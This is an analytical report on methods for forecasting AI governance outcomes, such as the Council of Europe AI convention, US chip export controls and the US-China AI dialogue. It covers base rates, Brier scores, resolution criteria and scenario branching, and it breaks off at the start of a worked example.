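# Forecasting AI governance: methods for predicting treaties, export controls and international bodies, and how well they work

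## What a governance forecast is and why it is difficult

Forecasting AI governance means estimating how likely governments or international bodies are to make a particular decision about artificial intelligence by a given date. A forecaster might ask whether a treaty will enter into force before 2029, or whether the United States will let a certain chip reach China next year, and answer with a probability. People who plan around AI want these forecasts because they commit money and staff before the decisions are made. Forecasters took their methods from older work on predicting weather, elections and wars, and they have only a short record in AI governance.

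*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) defines AI governance as the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI, including company policies and technical standards as well as law. The governance outcomes that forecasters try to predict here are a narrower category. They are decisions or acts about AI by governments or international bodies, such as signing a treaty, issuing an export rule or founding an institution.

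### Three families of outcome

Agreements between states are the most visible family. On 17 May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of European states that is separate from the European Union, adopted a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Only the European Union had taken the further step of ratifying it, which makes a signatory a full party, and it did so on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian analysis,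 explains that the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. Four are still missing, and at least three of those must come from member states because the EU is not one.

A government can impose export controls on AI chips without another country's agreement and can change them in a day. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department extended the controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran and Cuba must now identify their end users, and chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face extra licensing requirements (ETV Bharat, *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI*, 2026). ETV Bharat reported that the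 rule took effect immediately, but Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* gives the date as 19 November, so a forecast with a deadline between those dates could be judged right or wrong depending on the source. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200 is still the best Nvidia chip China may buy under licence (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

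International bodies range from treaty organisations with inspectors to a standing communication line between two governments. The newest example is one of the more modest. In September 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping established a U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI) and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House promised the next exchange by November. The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither AsiaOne's account of their talks nor KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) mentions the channel, and it is unclear whether it operates yet.

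The families overlap. The Council of Europe convention provides for a Conference of the Parties, a forum that would interpret the text and monitor how states carry it out. The forum starts work only when the convention enters into force, so a forecast about it depends largely on a forecast about ratifications. Portfolio suggests that ratifications also depend on the forum, since some governments may hesitate to ratify because it would then begin to shape what others expect of them.

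### Probabilities, base rates and the Brier score

One open question in December 2026 is whether leaders at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027 will adopt an international AI safety "pact". British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants rich countries to agree on one there, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of reporting by Politico. He would need American and Chinese consent, and few people know what form the pact would take.

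Commentators usually answer such questions in words that fit any result. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) adds in its headline that readers shouldn't count the two men out either. That is a fair summary of an unclear situation, but nobody could later check it. A probability forecast uses a number between 0 and 1 instead. Someone who gives the Manchester pact a 20% chance is saying that it is unlikely but four times as likely as something at 5%, and a planner can act on that difference.

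Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is the share of similar past cases (the reference class) in which the outcome occurred. The Council of Europe convention, for example, had ten signatories on its opening day, 5 September 2024, and one of them had ratified it by late October 2026, which gives a base rate of 10% over roughly two years. Counting all 21 signatories lowers the rate to about 5%, but that class includes Albania, which signed only in June 2026 and had hardly had time to ratify. The one opening-day signatory that ratified was the EU, so if the question is only about states, the rate is zero out of nine. Ratification by a state is still possible, but nine cases are too few to distinguish a 2% chance from a 10% chance, so the forecaster will have to look at other treaties.

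A forecaster is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events to which she gives 20% happen about one time in five. Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts. If she gives a 20% chance that G20 leaders will adopt a pact in Manchester and they do, the outcome does not refute her forecast, since one-in-five events do happen. A long list of 20% forecasts of which half came true would count against her.

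The Brier score puts a number on each forecast. It takes its name from Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question it is

(f − o)²

where f is the forecast probability and o is the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The forecaster averages the result over all her questions, and lower is better. A 20% forecast scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if the event fails to occur and (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if it happens. Brier's original version adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no" together and so gives values twice as large, which is worth checking before comparing scores from different publications.

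The table shows four possible forecasts. The last column gives the average score over many questions where the event happens 20% of the time.

| Forecast | Score if it does not happen | Score if it happens | Average when the true rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The honest 20% forecast has the best average score, and the same is true of honest forecasts in general. If the true probability is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term reflects how uncertain the event is, which the forecaster cannot change. The second term is the penalty for error, and it is zero only when f equals p. Exaggerating in either direction therefore worsens the average score, even if it sometimes improves the score on a single question.

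### Why governance is hard to forecast

AI governance offers too few independent questions to show reliably which of two similar forecasters is better. Suppose that the true chance on every question is 20%, and that one forecaster says 20% while another says 30%. On the Brier score, the first is better by 0.01 per question on average. On any single question, though, she scores better by 0.05 if the event doesn't happen and worse by 0.15 if it does, so it takes about 250 independent questions before the expected gap is twice its standard error. There is only one clear example of a binding international AI treaty, and it is not in force. The closest precedent for a US-Chinese understanding on military AI is the November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans must keep the decision to use nuclear weapons, which Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat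 algoritmus* recalls. The RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) finds the same shortage in forecasts of when AI will match humans at most economically valuable work, where too few have resolved for anyone to check the field's calibration.

A few people make many of these decisions, often in private. Bessent said on television that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen the day before that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. No written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's summary mentioned keeping AI under human control but named no limits on military systems, Centrum.cz noted. Statistical patterns across many governments are little help in predicting a conversation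 between two men. Chip policy also depends on a few people, so a forecaster could understand the law and the technology perfectly and still miss a decision. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent has taken a harder line, KJZZ reported, and the president has acknowledged both views. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ETV Bharat.

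Policy can reverse quickly when so few people decide it. The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia’s downsized AI chip* reported that in November 2025 the White House moved to block sales to China of the B30A, a scaled-down version of Nvidia's then newest design. A month later the government approved exports of the H200, a powerful chip from the previous generation, which Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* called "an unexpected U-turn". The B30A stayed banned, so a forecast that it would remain so would have been right, but a forecast that controls would keep tightening would have been wrong.

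Trump's position on international rules moved about as fast, at least in public. In late September 2026 he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Eight weeks later he announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. Anyone relying on his speeches would have given that a very low probability. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, provided a better clue, having already described a first AI dialogue between the two governments while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. Forecasters could also overrate the reversal, because the announcement came without a text or a timetable. Whether it should count as a "yes" depends on how the forecaster had worded the question.

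Governance also follows AI progress and AI incidents, which are hard to predict. Forecasts of progress change a great deal. Sarma and colleagues cite two expert surveys, taken a year apart, between which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047. They add that the framing of the question alone can shift such estimates by 10 to 15 years. Incidents can set the timing of a measure that was long in preparation. The House of Representatives had already passed a bill to extend US export controls to remote access when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. The remote-access rule followed within days. The scandal may not have caused the rule, but a forecaster who estimated the rule's date in October could hardly have allowed for the scandal. Similarly, the "joint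 guardrails" came amid growing technology outages in the United States that had led Trump to replace his cyber director. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that he expects deadly AI mistakes in the military to recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". If he is right, the probability of a military AI treaty depends heavily on the probability of such an error.

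A last difficulty, which weather forecasters do not face, is that a published forecast may change the decision it predicts. For instance, companies that read that an export ban is likely may lobby against it.

### Adoption and effect

Whether governments will adopt a measure and whether it will work are separate questions, and a forecaster can be right about one and badly wrong about the other. For example, someone who predicted in 2025 that Washington would permit sales of H200 chips to China was right. But a year later Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" from Chinese buyers, who were trying to build their own chips, so anyone who inferred large sales from the permission was probably wrong.

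Restrictions, like permissions, can fall short of their purpose. Singh cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access could account for a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Those estimates predate any evidence of the November rule's effects, but they suggest how much the earlier controls left open even while in force. The effects of the military understanding between Trump and Xi cannot be measured yet, because neither government has explained how it would work in practice or how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out. Technical limits can also make a policy ineffective. Reuel and colleagues give the example of watermarking, which places hidden signals in AI-generated content so that software can detect it.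 Policymakers in several governments have taken it up, though it is unclear whether current methods achieve what they want.

Predicting whether a measure will be adopted requires evidence about interests, procedures, calendars and personalities, while predicting its effect requires evidence about enforcement, evasion and engineering. The following sections cover methods for forecasting adoption and discuss effects only where a single method predicts both.

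Even a good adoption forecast leaves a decision-maker with a gap. A 20% chance of an event, Sarma and colleagues observe, says little about whether a given course of action would shift that chance, and they recommend asking conditional questions, which give the probability under one policy or circumstance and then under another. For the Manchester pact, a British official would learn more from two numbers, one with American support and one without, than from a single average of both. This is a reason to settle the circumstances early, before anyone names a probability. The work then runs in this order:

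1. Write a question that evidence can settle by a fixed date.
2. State the background conditions, the states of the world that the actors do not control.
3. Find a base rate in similar past cases.
4. Adjust it by judgement, preferably that of several people.
5. Simulate the actors where their reactions to one another matter.
6. Score the forecast once the outcome is known.

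## Writing a question that can be settled

Two people who disagree about the claim "international AI governance is dying" could agree on everything that happened over the next five years and still disagree about who was right. To make the claim checkable, a forecaster has to write down who must act, what they must do, how much of it is enough, by what date, and which published record will settle the matter. These are the question's resolution criteria. They are good enough when a stranger could apply them later without asking the forecaster what she meant.

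Leicht makes a more careful version of the claim than most in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*. He argues that national interests, political incentives and slow diplomacy make "meaningful a priori international governance nearly impossible". He uses "a priori" for institutions, treaties or conditional commitments that governments create before anyone develops and deploys powerful AI. He expects leaders to strike narrow deals in a hurry instead, once a problem has become damaging. He suggests that the best example may be the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme, which addressed one risk from one country and won American, Chinese and Russian support.

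As it stands, no event could refute this forecast. A defender can call any treaty that appears not "meaningful", and nobody has set a date for the arrival of powerful AI. Without the word "meaningful", on the other hand, the forecast is hard to square with the Council of Europe's convention. A rewritten version might look like this:

| Part | Leicht's wording | A version that evidence can settle |
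|---|---|---|
| Actors | "international" | The governments of the United States and China, with or without others |
| Act | "governance" | Both sign a single written agreement on AI |
| Threshold | "meaningful" | The text obliges both to limit the training or release of AI models, or to let outsiders inspect it |
| Deadline | Before powerful AI | Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2029 |
| Source | None | The full text, published by either government; speeches and fact sheets do not count |

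The question names these actors because Leicht argues that most agreements without the United States would be a farce and that a Chinese-led effort would fail without American backing. It replaces his "powerful AI" with a fixed date, because a question that waits for powerful AI might never resolve. Leicht would also have to give a probability, since one reader may take "nearly impossible" to mean 1% and another 5%.

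This question tests Leicht's pessimism but not his theory, because someone who expects no deal of any kind would give the same low probability. A companion question can separate the two views: in the same period, will the two governments sign an agreement limited to one kind of AI harm, within twelve months of an incident named in the agreement? Leicht should give this a much higher probability than the general pessimist would. If neither agreement exists by the end of 2029, his first forecast will score well, but his account of how governance happens will have gained no support.

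### The stages of a treaty

"Will there be an AI treaty?" could mean at least five different questions, depending on which stage of the treaty process counts. The Council of Europe's convention has passed some of these stages and is stuck at another.

| Stage | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|
| Negotiating mandate | Feasibility work from 2019, drafting committee from 2022 |
| Adopted text | 17 May 2024 |
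| Signature | Open since 5 September 2024; 21 signatories |
| Ratification | One, by the EU on 15 May 2026 |
| Entry into force | Not yet |

The early stages of the AI treaty took years. According to European Sources Online's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024), one committee examined whether such a treaty was feasible, and a second then drafted and negotiated it. Suppose, with invented numbers, a forecaster in 2022 gave an 80% chance that the negotiators would adopt a text, a 90% chance that enough governments would then sign it, and a 30% chance that enough of those would ratify it by her deadline. Her probability for a treaty in force would be 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.3, or about 22%. A colleague who heard her say "a treaty is likely" would probably think of the 80% chance of adoption. The text has since been adopted and enough governments have signed it, so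 only ratification remains uncertain.

Governments have reasons to sign a treaty without ratifying it. Portfolio points out that signing brings an immediate reputational gain, while ratification can require a parliamentary vote, consultation between ministries and new domestic rules. Even without ratification, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires signatories to refrain from acts that would defeat a treaty's object and purpose. Forecasters should ask about signature if they care about that duty, and about ratification if they care about full legal obligation.

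Deadlines need the same care. According to LexBlog, the convention enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period, which starts with the fifth qualifying ratification. Four ratifications are still missing this autumn, so the convention cannot enter into force in 2026. To be in force by 31 December 2027, it needs the fifth ratification by the end of August 2027. A forecaster who allows for ratifications up to December will therefore give too high a probability.

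The source used to resolve a question matters because secondary reports can be wrong. An August 2025 update to Werner's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024) reported that the United Kingdom, France and Norway, among others, had ratified the convention and that it would enter into force that November. None of this happened, and France is not among the signatories listed by the Council of Europe. A question that relied on "credible media reports" could have resolved yes because of that update. Using the Council of Europe's own ratification table as the source would have prevented this error.

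### From an export rule to a delivered chip

Export controls also have stages, and these can be far apart, as they were for the H200. In May 2026, the forecast that "the United States will let China have the H200" was right or wrong depending on which stage its author meant.

| Stage | Position in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Policy announced | Yes, by Trump in December 2025 |
| Rule in force | Yes, published on 15 January 2026 |
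| Licences granted | Yes, to about ten Chinese firms |
| Chips delivered | None reported |

The January rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review and attached conditions, including independent testing in the United States and a cap on shipments at half the volume sold to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Goel's *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* reports, from congressional documents, that between December and May the Commerce Department approved more than 879,000 chips out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell, a total that includes a comparable AMD processor. Tencent received permission for all the chips it had requested, but Alibaba got 75,000 of roughly 950,000, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech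 giants*. The questions "Will Alibaba get a licence?" and "Will Alibaba get all the chips it asked for?" therefore had opposite answers.

On 14 July, seven months after Trump's announcement, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far". AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) also quotes him as saying "very few". Neither phrase could settle a question, because neither specifies a number of chips. Part of the delay came from China, which required its own import licences. James (2026) reported the first approved deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, only in August, in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. A forecaster who listed only the American stages would have missed that China could also stop the sale.

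A question about exports to China should specify whether "China" includes Hong Kong. Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, noted that Kessler's figure covered both the mainland and Hong Kong. The distinction made little difference in July but mattered a great deal by November, when Financial Express, citing Reuters, reported that about 600,000 H200 chips were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, while several large Chinese companies had obtained about 10,000 each. On those figures, a question about 100,000 chips reaching "China" would resolve yes if Hong Kong counts and probably no if it doesn't.

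The Hong Kong figure is somewhat doubtful. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October. That is $4,000 per chip for 600,000 chips, a small fraction of the price of an H200, so either the count is too high or Nvidia had not yet recorded most of those chips as sales. A question writer can avoid this problem by naming Nvidia's quarterly accounts as the source, but would then have to ask about all licensed Hopper-generation chips, because Nvidia does not report the H200 separately.

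Finally, a stage can reverse. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping H200s to China. "Will Nvidia have shipped H200s to China by 30 November?" therefore resolves yes, but "Will Nvidia be shipping H200s to China on 30 November?" resolves no.

### Bodies that exist on paper

Announcing, founding and funding an international body are separate steps, each of which can happen without the next, and a funded body may still do nothing. A legal act or a first meeting can settle whether the body was founded, and an adopted budget can settle whether it was funded. Money and staff need a separate question because a body can lose them after it opens. Leicht recalls how close the US government came to accidentally closing its own AI Safety Institute.

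To forecast whether a body will be "working", the forecaster has to name an output, such as a published report or a completed inspection. On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who coordinate federal AI policy. Its report is due within 120 days, which is by 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement. Anyone can check whether the group publishes a report by then, but not whether it is effective.

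A new body can take months to hold its first meeting after it is announced, even when both sides want it. Trump and Xi agreed on a Board of Trade in May 2026, and officials held its first meeting, by video, six months later, on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The board deals with tariffs and farm goods, which are easier subjects than AI. This is only one case, but it should make forecasters cautious about any promise that a US-Chinese AI body will start within weeks.

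### Is the White House accord regulation?

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarises the text, in which the companies voluntarily accept four layers of control: internal monitoring of their models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

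If someone had asked in August whether the United States would "regulate frontier AI" by the end of the year, the answer would now be disputed. Crowell & Moring's article describes the White House's accord with the AI industry as a "voluntary regulatory framework". According to Robles's *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026), the vice president praised it as a way of working with companies instead of regulating them. Trump called it "morally binding", though Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

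These criteria would have settled the matter:

> The question resolves Yes if, by 31 December 2026, Congress enacts a law or a federal agency publishes a final rule that requires developers of frontier AI models to take a safety measure and sets a legal penalty for failing to do so. Voluntary commitments and penalties under laws already in force do not count.

The accord does not meet them. The last clause is needed because the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and if it punished one for breaking a public safety promise, some people would say that the accord had acquired legal force. A forecaster interested in cooperation between companies should ask a different question, such as whether at least five leading developers will sign a common safety commitment by the same date. That question resolved yes in September.

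Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported at the time that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. So far, it has followed up with a timetable. After a meeting on 3 December, it announced that the companies had agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and had committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the statement as saying that the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the January date, so a company could miss that date for the review without breaking its word.

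These dates could almost serve as forecasting questions as they stand, but a few details need to be settled. A company could hire an auditor without telling anyone, so the criteria should require a public announcement that names the auditor. They should also define "external auditor", because the accord's signatories could choose very different kinds. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises the problem of who audits the auditors, though her firm sells such assessments and would gain from strict standards. Open Magazine names xAI among the signatories, while the December statement names SpaceX, so the question should refer to "all six signatories or their parent companies" to cover both.

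### Is the US–China dialogue an agreement?

The headline of Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, is fair in everyday English, but the two governments published slightly different texts. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both. In the American text, the countries "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue whose next exchange would occur "by November 2026". In the Chinese text, they agreed on the establishment of an AI Dialogue whose next exchange would occur "in November 2026", so an October meeting would have satisfied only the American wording.

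If "agreement" means a single text that both governments signed, the September announcements do not qualify. A looser criterion is more useful here:

> The question resolves Yes if, within seven days of the leaders' meeting, both governments publish statements that commit them to the same specific measure, even if they call it by different names.

The September outcome passes because both texts promise a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The November understanding on military AI fails because neither government put it in a published statement. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026) reports Xi as saying only that the two countries "should" ensure human control of AI.

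Whether the promised exchange took place is a separate question. On 10 November Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The presidents discussed AI on 19 November, but press accounts of the summit mention no separate session of the dialogue. The answer is yes if any official conversation about AI risks counts, but probably no, based on the public record in early December, if at least one government must publicly identify a meeting as a session of the dialogue.

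The stricter version is better for anyone who wants to know whether a lasting body is forming, since presidents can talk about AI without one. It also needs a default, such as resolving to no if neither government has reported a session by 31 December. Otherwise, the possibility of a secret meeting could keep the question open indefinitely. Loose wording would be especially risky with this summit because people could cite the day of the talks as proof of cooperation or of its absence. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reported that Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders the same day that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

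### Choosing which questions to ask

A question can have perfect criteria and still not be worth forecasting. It is easy to settle whether the Council of Europe convention gains a 22nd signatory, but the answer would hardly change anyone's plans. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, tested a way of finding more useful questions about AI risk. The same method could be used for AI governance.

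The method starts from an "ultimate question" that matters but can't be checked soon. The researchers used the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Each interviewee gave a probability for the ultimate question, then named earlier events that would shift it substantially and had at least a 10% chance of happening. For two to five of these events, the interviewee estimated how far the probability would move. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram in which each node is an event and each link records how much that event raises or lowers the probability of the next one.

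The team then turned the suggestions into 75 questions with full resolution criteria. One concern experts raised was that AI systems might strip people of basic freedoms through administrative decisions. The resulting question resolves yes if, for instance, AI systems in some country prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election by 2030.

Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how they would revise their view of extinction risk either way. From these answers the researchers calculated the question's value of information, which is how much its answer would change a person's belief on average. They note that several formulas can express this idea. A simple one uses the Brier score's uncertainty term from the previous section:

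V = c(p₁ − p)² + (1 − c)(p₀ − p)²

Here p is the current probability of the final outcome, c is the probability of the earlier event, and p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of the final outcome if that event happens and if it does not. Dividing V by p(1 − p) gives the share of the current uncertainty that the answer should remove. The next table applies this to an invented example, in which a forecaster gives a 10% chance to a binding US–China treaty limiting AI by 2035.

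| Earlier event | Chance of event | Treaty if it happens | Treaty if not | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dialogue holds a session by mid-2027 | 80% | 11% | 6% | 0.4% |
| Both governments publish a joint text on inspecting data centres by 2029 | 10% | 46% | 6% | 16% |
| The two countries merge their AI research programmes by 2029 | 0.1% | 90% | 9.9% | 0.7% |

Of the three questions, the one about the joint text is the most useful to track. A merger of research programmes would greatly change the forecaster's view, but it is so unlikely that she would learn almost nothing, on average, from asking about it. A session of the dialogue is likely, but it would barely change her view.

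McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 questions from their trees with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than every one of the ten. Among questions that resolve by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative (p = .025, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a gap about one time in forty). For questions that resolve between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven but not statistically significant. The absolute values were small. The best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and an ineffectual response, would remove 6.34% of the uncertainty about extinction risk. A popular question about restrictions on computing power would remove only 0.13%, though it could be very informative to a chip exporter.

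The ninefold advantage is over a weak baseline, because users of forecasting platforms choose questions that interest them, and nobody had selected the popular ones as indicators of extinction. The ratings also came from only eight people, who made some of their forecasts in under a minute, and they measure how far those people expect to change their minds. Nobody can check whether they will until questions begin to resolve in 2030. The full procedure is also expensive, and the researchers suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future.

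Deciding on the ultimate question first and then asking a few knowledgeable people what would change their minds about it takes little effort, and may be the most valuable part of the method for a governance forecaster. If someone at a chip company had done this in December 2025, with H200 deliveries to China as the ultimate question, a specialist on Beijing's industrial policy might well have named Chinese import approval, a stage that a close reading of American export rules would not have revealed.

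## Stating the external conditions before forecasting

Many governance outcomes depend partly on events that no government decides. Whether the United States and China agree to limit the training of AI models, for instance, may depend on whether an AI system causes a disaster first and on how quickly the technology advances. These are called background conditions, or exogenous conditions. A forecaster who states them before giving a probability has to make her assumptions explicit, which can change the forecast a good deal. Sarma and colleagues cite wargames from 2024 in which the players' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined human-level AI and how soon they expected it.

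### Describing the present, assuming a future, and branching

Three practices are called "stating the conditions." One is describing the present, which means listing relevant facts that anyone can already check. For a forecast made in December 2026 about a US–China agreement, the list would include the dialogue the two governments set up in September, the Shenzhen summit, and the lack of any written text on military AI. Such a briefing includes no assumptions about the future. It helps forecasters who don't know the facts, including AI models whose training data ends too early, though that case belongs under simulating the actors.

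People who design treaties often assume a single future and work out what would follow from it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sketches a path that starts with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, banks or hospitals, and later draws in other states. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which AI takes over much of AI research in the late 2020s, the international community has to shut down a dangerous system and delete every copy, and countries then agree to measures such as limits on new training runs. Both works label these paths hypothetical. A treaty can be almost certain within such a scenario and still be very unlikely overall. If the scenario has a 2%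 chance of happening and leads to a treaty nine times in ten, it adds only 1.8 percentage points to the treaty's probability.

A single assumed future is better suited to testing a plan. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends writing out a plausible scenario in which a proposal makes the world better, and asking at each step what happens next and whether any actor is ignoring its own interests. The group found a flaw in its own plans this way. It wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before AI reached a level it calls the "superhuman coder", but realised that much of the technology for verifying a pause did not exist. It therefore added a crash programme to develop that technology earlier in the scenario. A forecaster can treat such a gap as a missing stage that needs its own probability, much like Chinese import approval for the H200 chips.

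Writing a detailed story can also distort a forecast because, as the AI Futures Project warns, people rate events as more likely once they can easily imagine them. Psychologists call this the simulation heuristic. The check on interests has a weakness too. A reader objected under the post that Trump's export policies do not follow any stable national interest, and the past year's reversals on chips partly support the objection. The group allows actors to depart from their interests, but says the scenario should then explain why.

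Branching means dividing the future into several cases, giving each a probability, and forecasting the outcome within each. Because the cases cover everything that could happen, weighting each forecast by its case's probability and adding the results gives an overall probability, which a single scenario cannot provide.

### Building the branches

The procedure has eight steps:

1. List everything that could noticeably change the probability of the outcome.
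2. Remove whatever the actors in the question control.
3. Keep the two or three influences that are both uncertain and important.
4. Define each by an observable test and a date.
5. Arrange them into branches so that exactly one will turn out to be true.
6. Give each branch a probability, and check that these add up to 100%.
7. Forecast the outcome in each branch as if that branch were certain.
8. Multiply each forecast by the probability of its branch, and add the results.

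Removing what the actors control is the hardest part, because what to remove depends on whose decision the question is about. As Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, writes, "a rigid parameter for one actor might be a lever for another". American export licences are a background condition when forecasting whether Beijing will let H200 chips into the country, but not when forecasting a US–China deal on chips, since Washington could change them as part of the deal. Similarly, a British official can treat American support for the Manchester pact as a background condition, but anyone forecasting the pact itself has to predict that support.

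Hardly any condition is wholly external, because governments affect how often accidents happen by regulating AI companies, and affect the pace of progress by restricting chip exports. A workable test is to count a condition as external if the actors couldn't bring it about or prevent it as part of the same negotiation. If two governments are discussing a treaty, a serious AI failure next year would count as external, while another meeting between them would not, since they can simply decide to hold one.

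A forecaster should create branches for an influence only if it is uncertain and would change the answer. China's nuclear arsenal matters a great deal to its bargaining position, but it is certain to exist next year, so it belongs in the background briefing. Each added yes-or-no condition doubles the number of branches, so three conditions produce eight branches and nine produce 512. Convergence Analysis cites work by Kilian and colleagues whose 14 parameters could combine into 15,116,544 scenarios, and it estimates that people can reason through the combinations directly for at most about four to six parameters. The limit is lower for a forecaster who needs a separate probability for every branch.

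Informed people disagree about which influences matter. In McCaslin and colleagues' study of extinction risk, superforecasters tended to find questions about concrete harms from AI most informative, while experts leaned towards questions about advanced capabilities and whether developers had managed to align AI with human intentions. The samples were small, but the results suggest choosing one condition about incidents and another about technical progress as a precaution.

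People who write scenarios for policymakers choose conditions by a different standard, so their lists need adjusting before a forecaster uses them. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, began its *Advanced AI Possible Futures* with 25 parameters and kept nine. It dropped public backlash and a global economic crisis as too far "upstream", meaning that they act mainly through other parameters, but kept a multilateral AI safety agreement and an escalating US–China rivalry. Someone forecasting an agreement would need to make the opposite choice, because backlash and recession are useful background conditions, whereas the agreement is the outcome being forecast and the two governments largely control their rivalry.

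CFG's definitions are more worth copying than its selection. It defines a safety agreement as one that binds at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, and restricts the development of AI models above a certain threshold. Its test for automated AI research is harder to apply, because a company could meet it without outsiders knowing. The test requires AI systems that can speed up research and development at least threefold, whether or not anyone uses them for it.

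### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The question is whether the United States and China will sign an agreement by 31 December 2029 that limits the training of frontier AI models (the most capable ones) and gives each side a way to verify that the other complies. Two background conditions define the branches, and evidence settles both by 31 December 2028:

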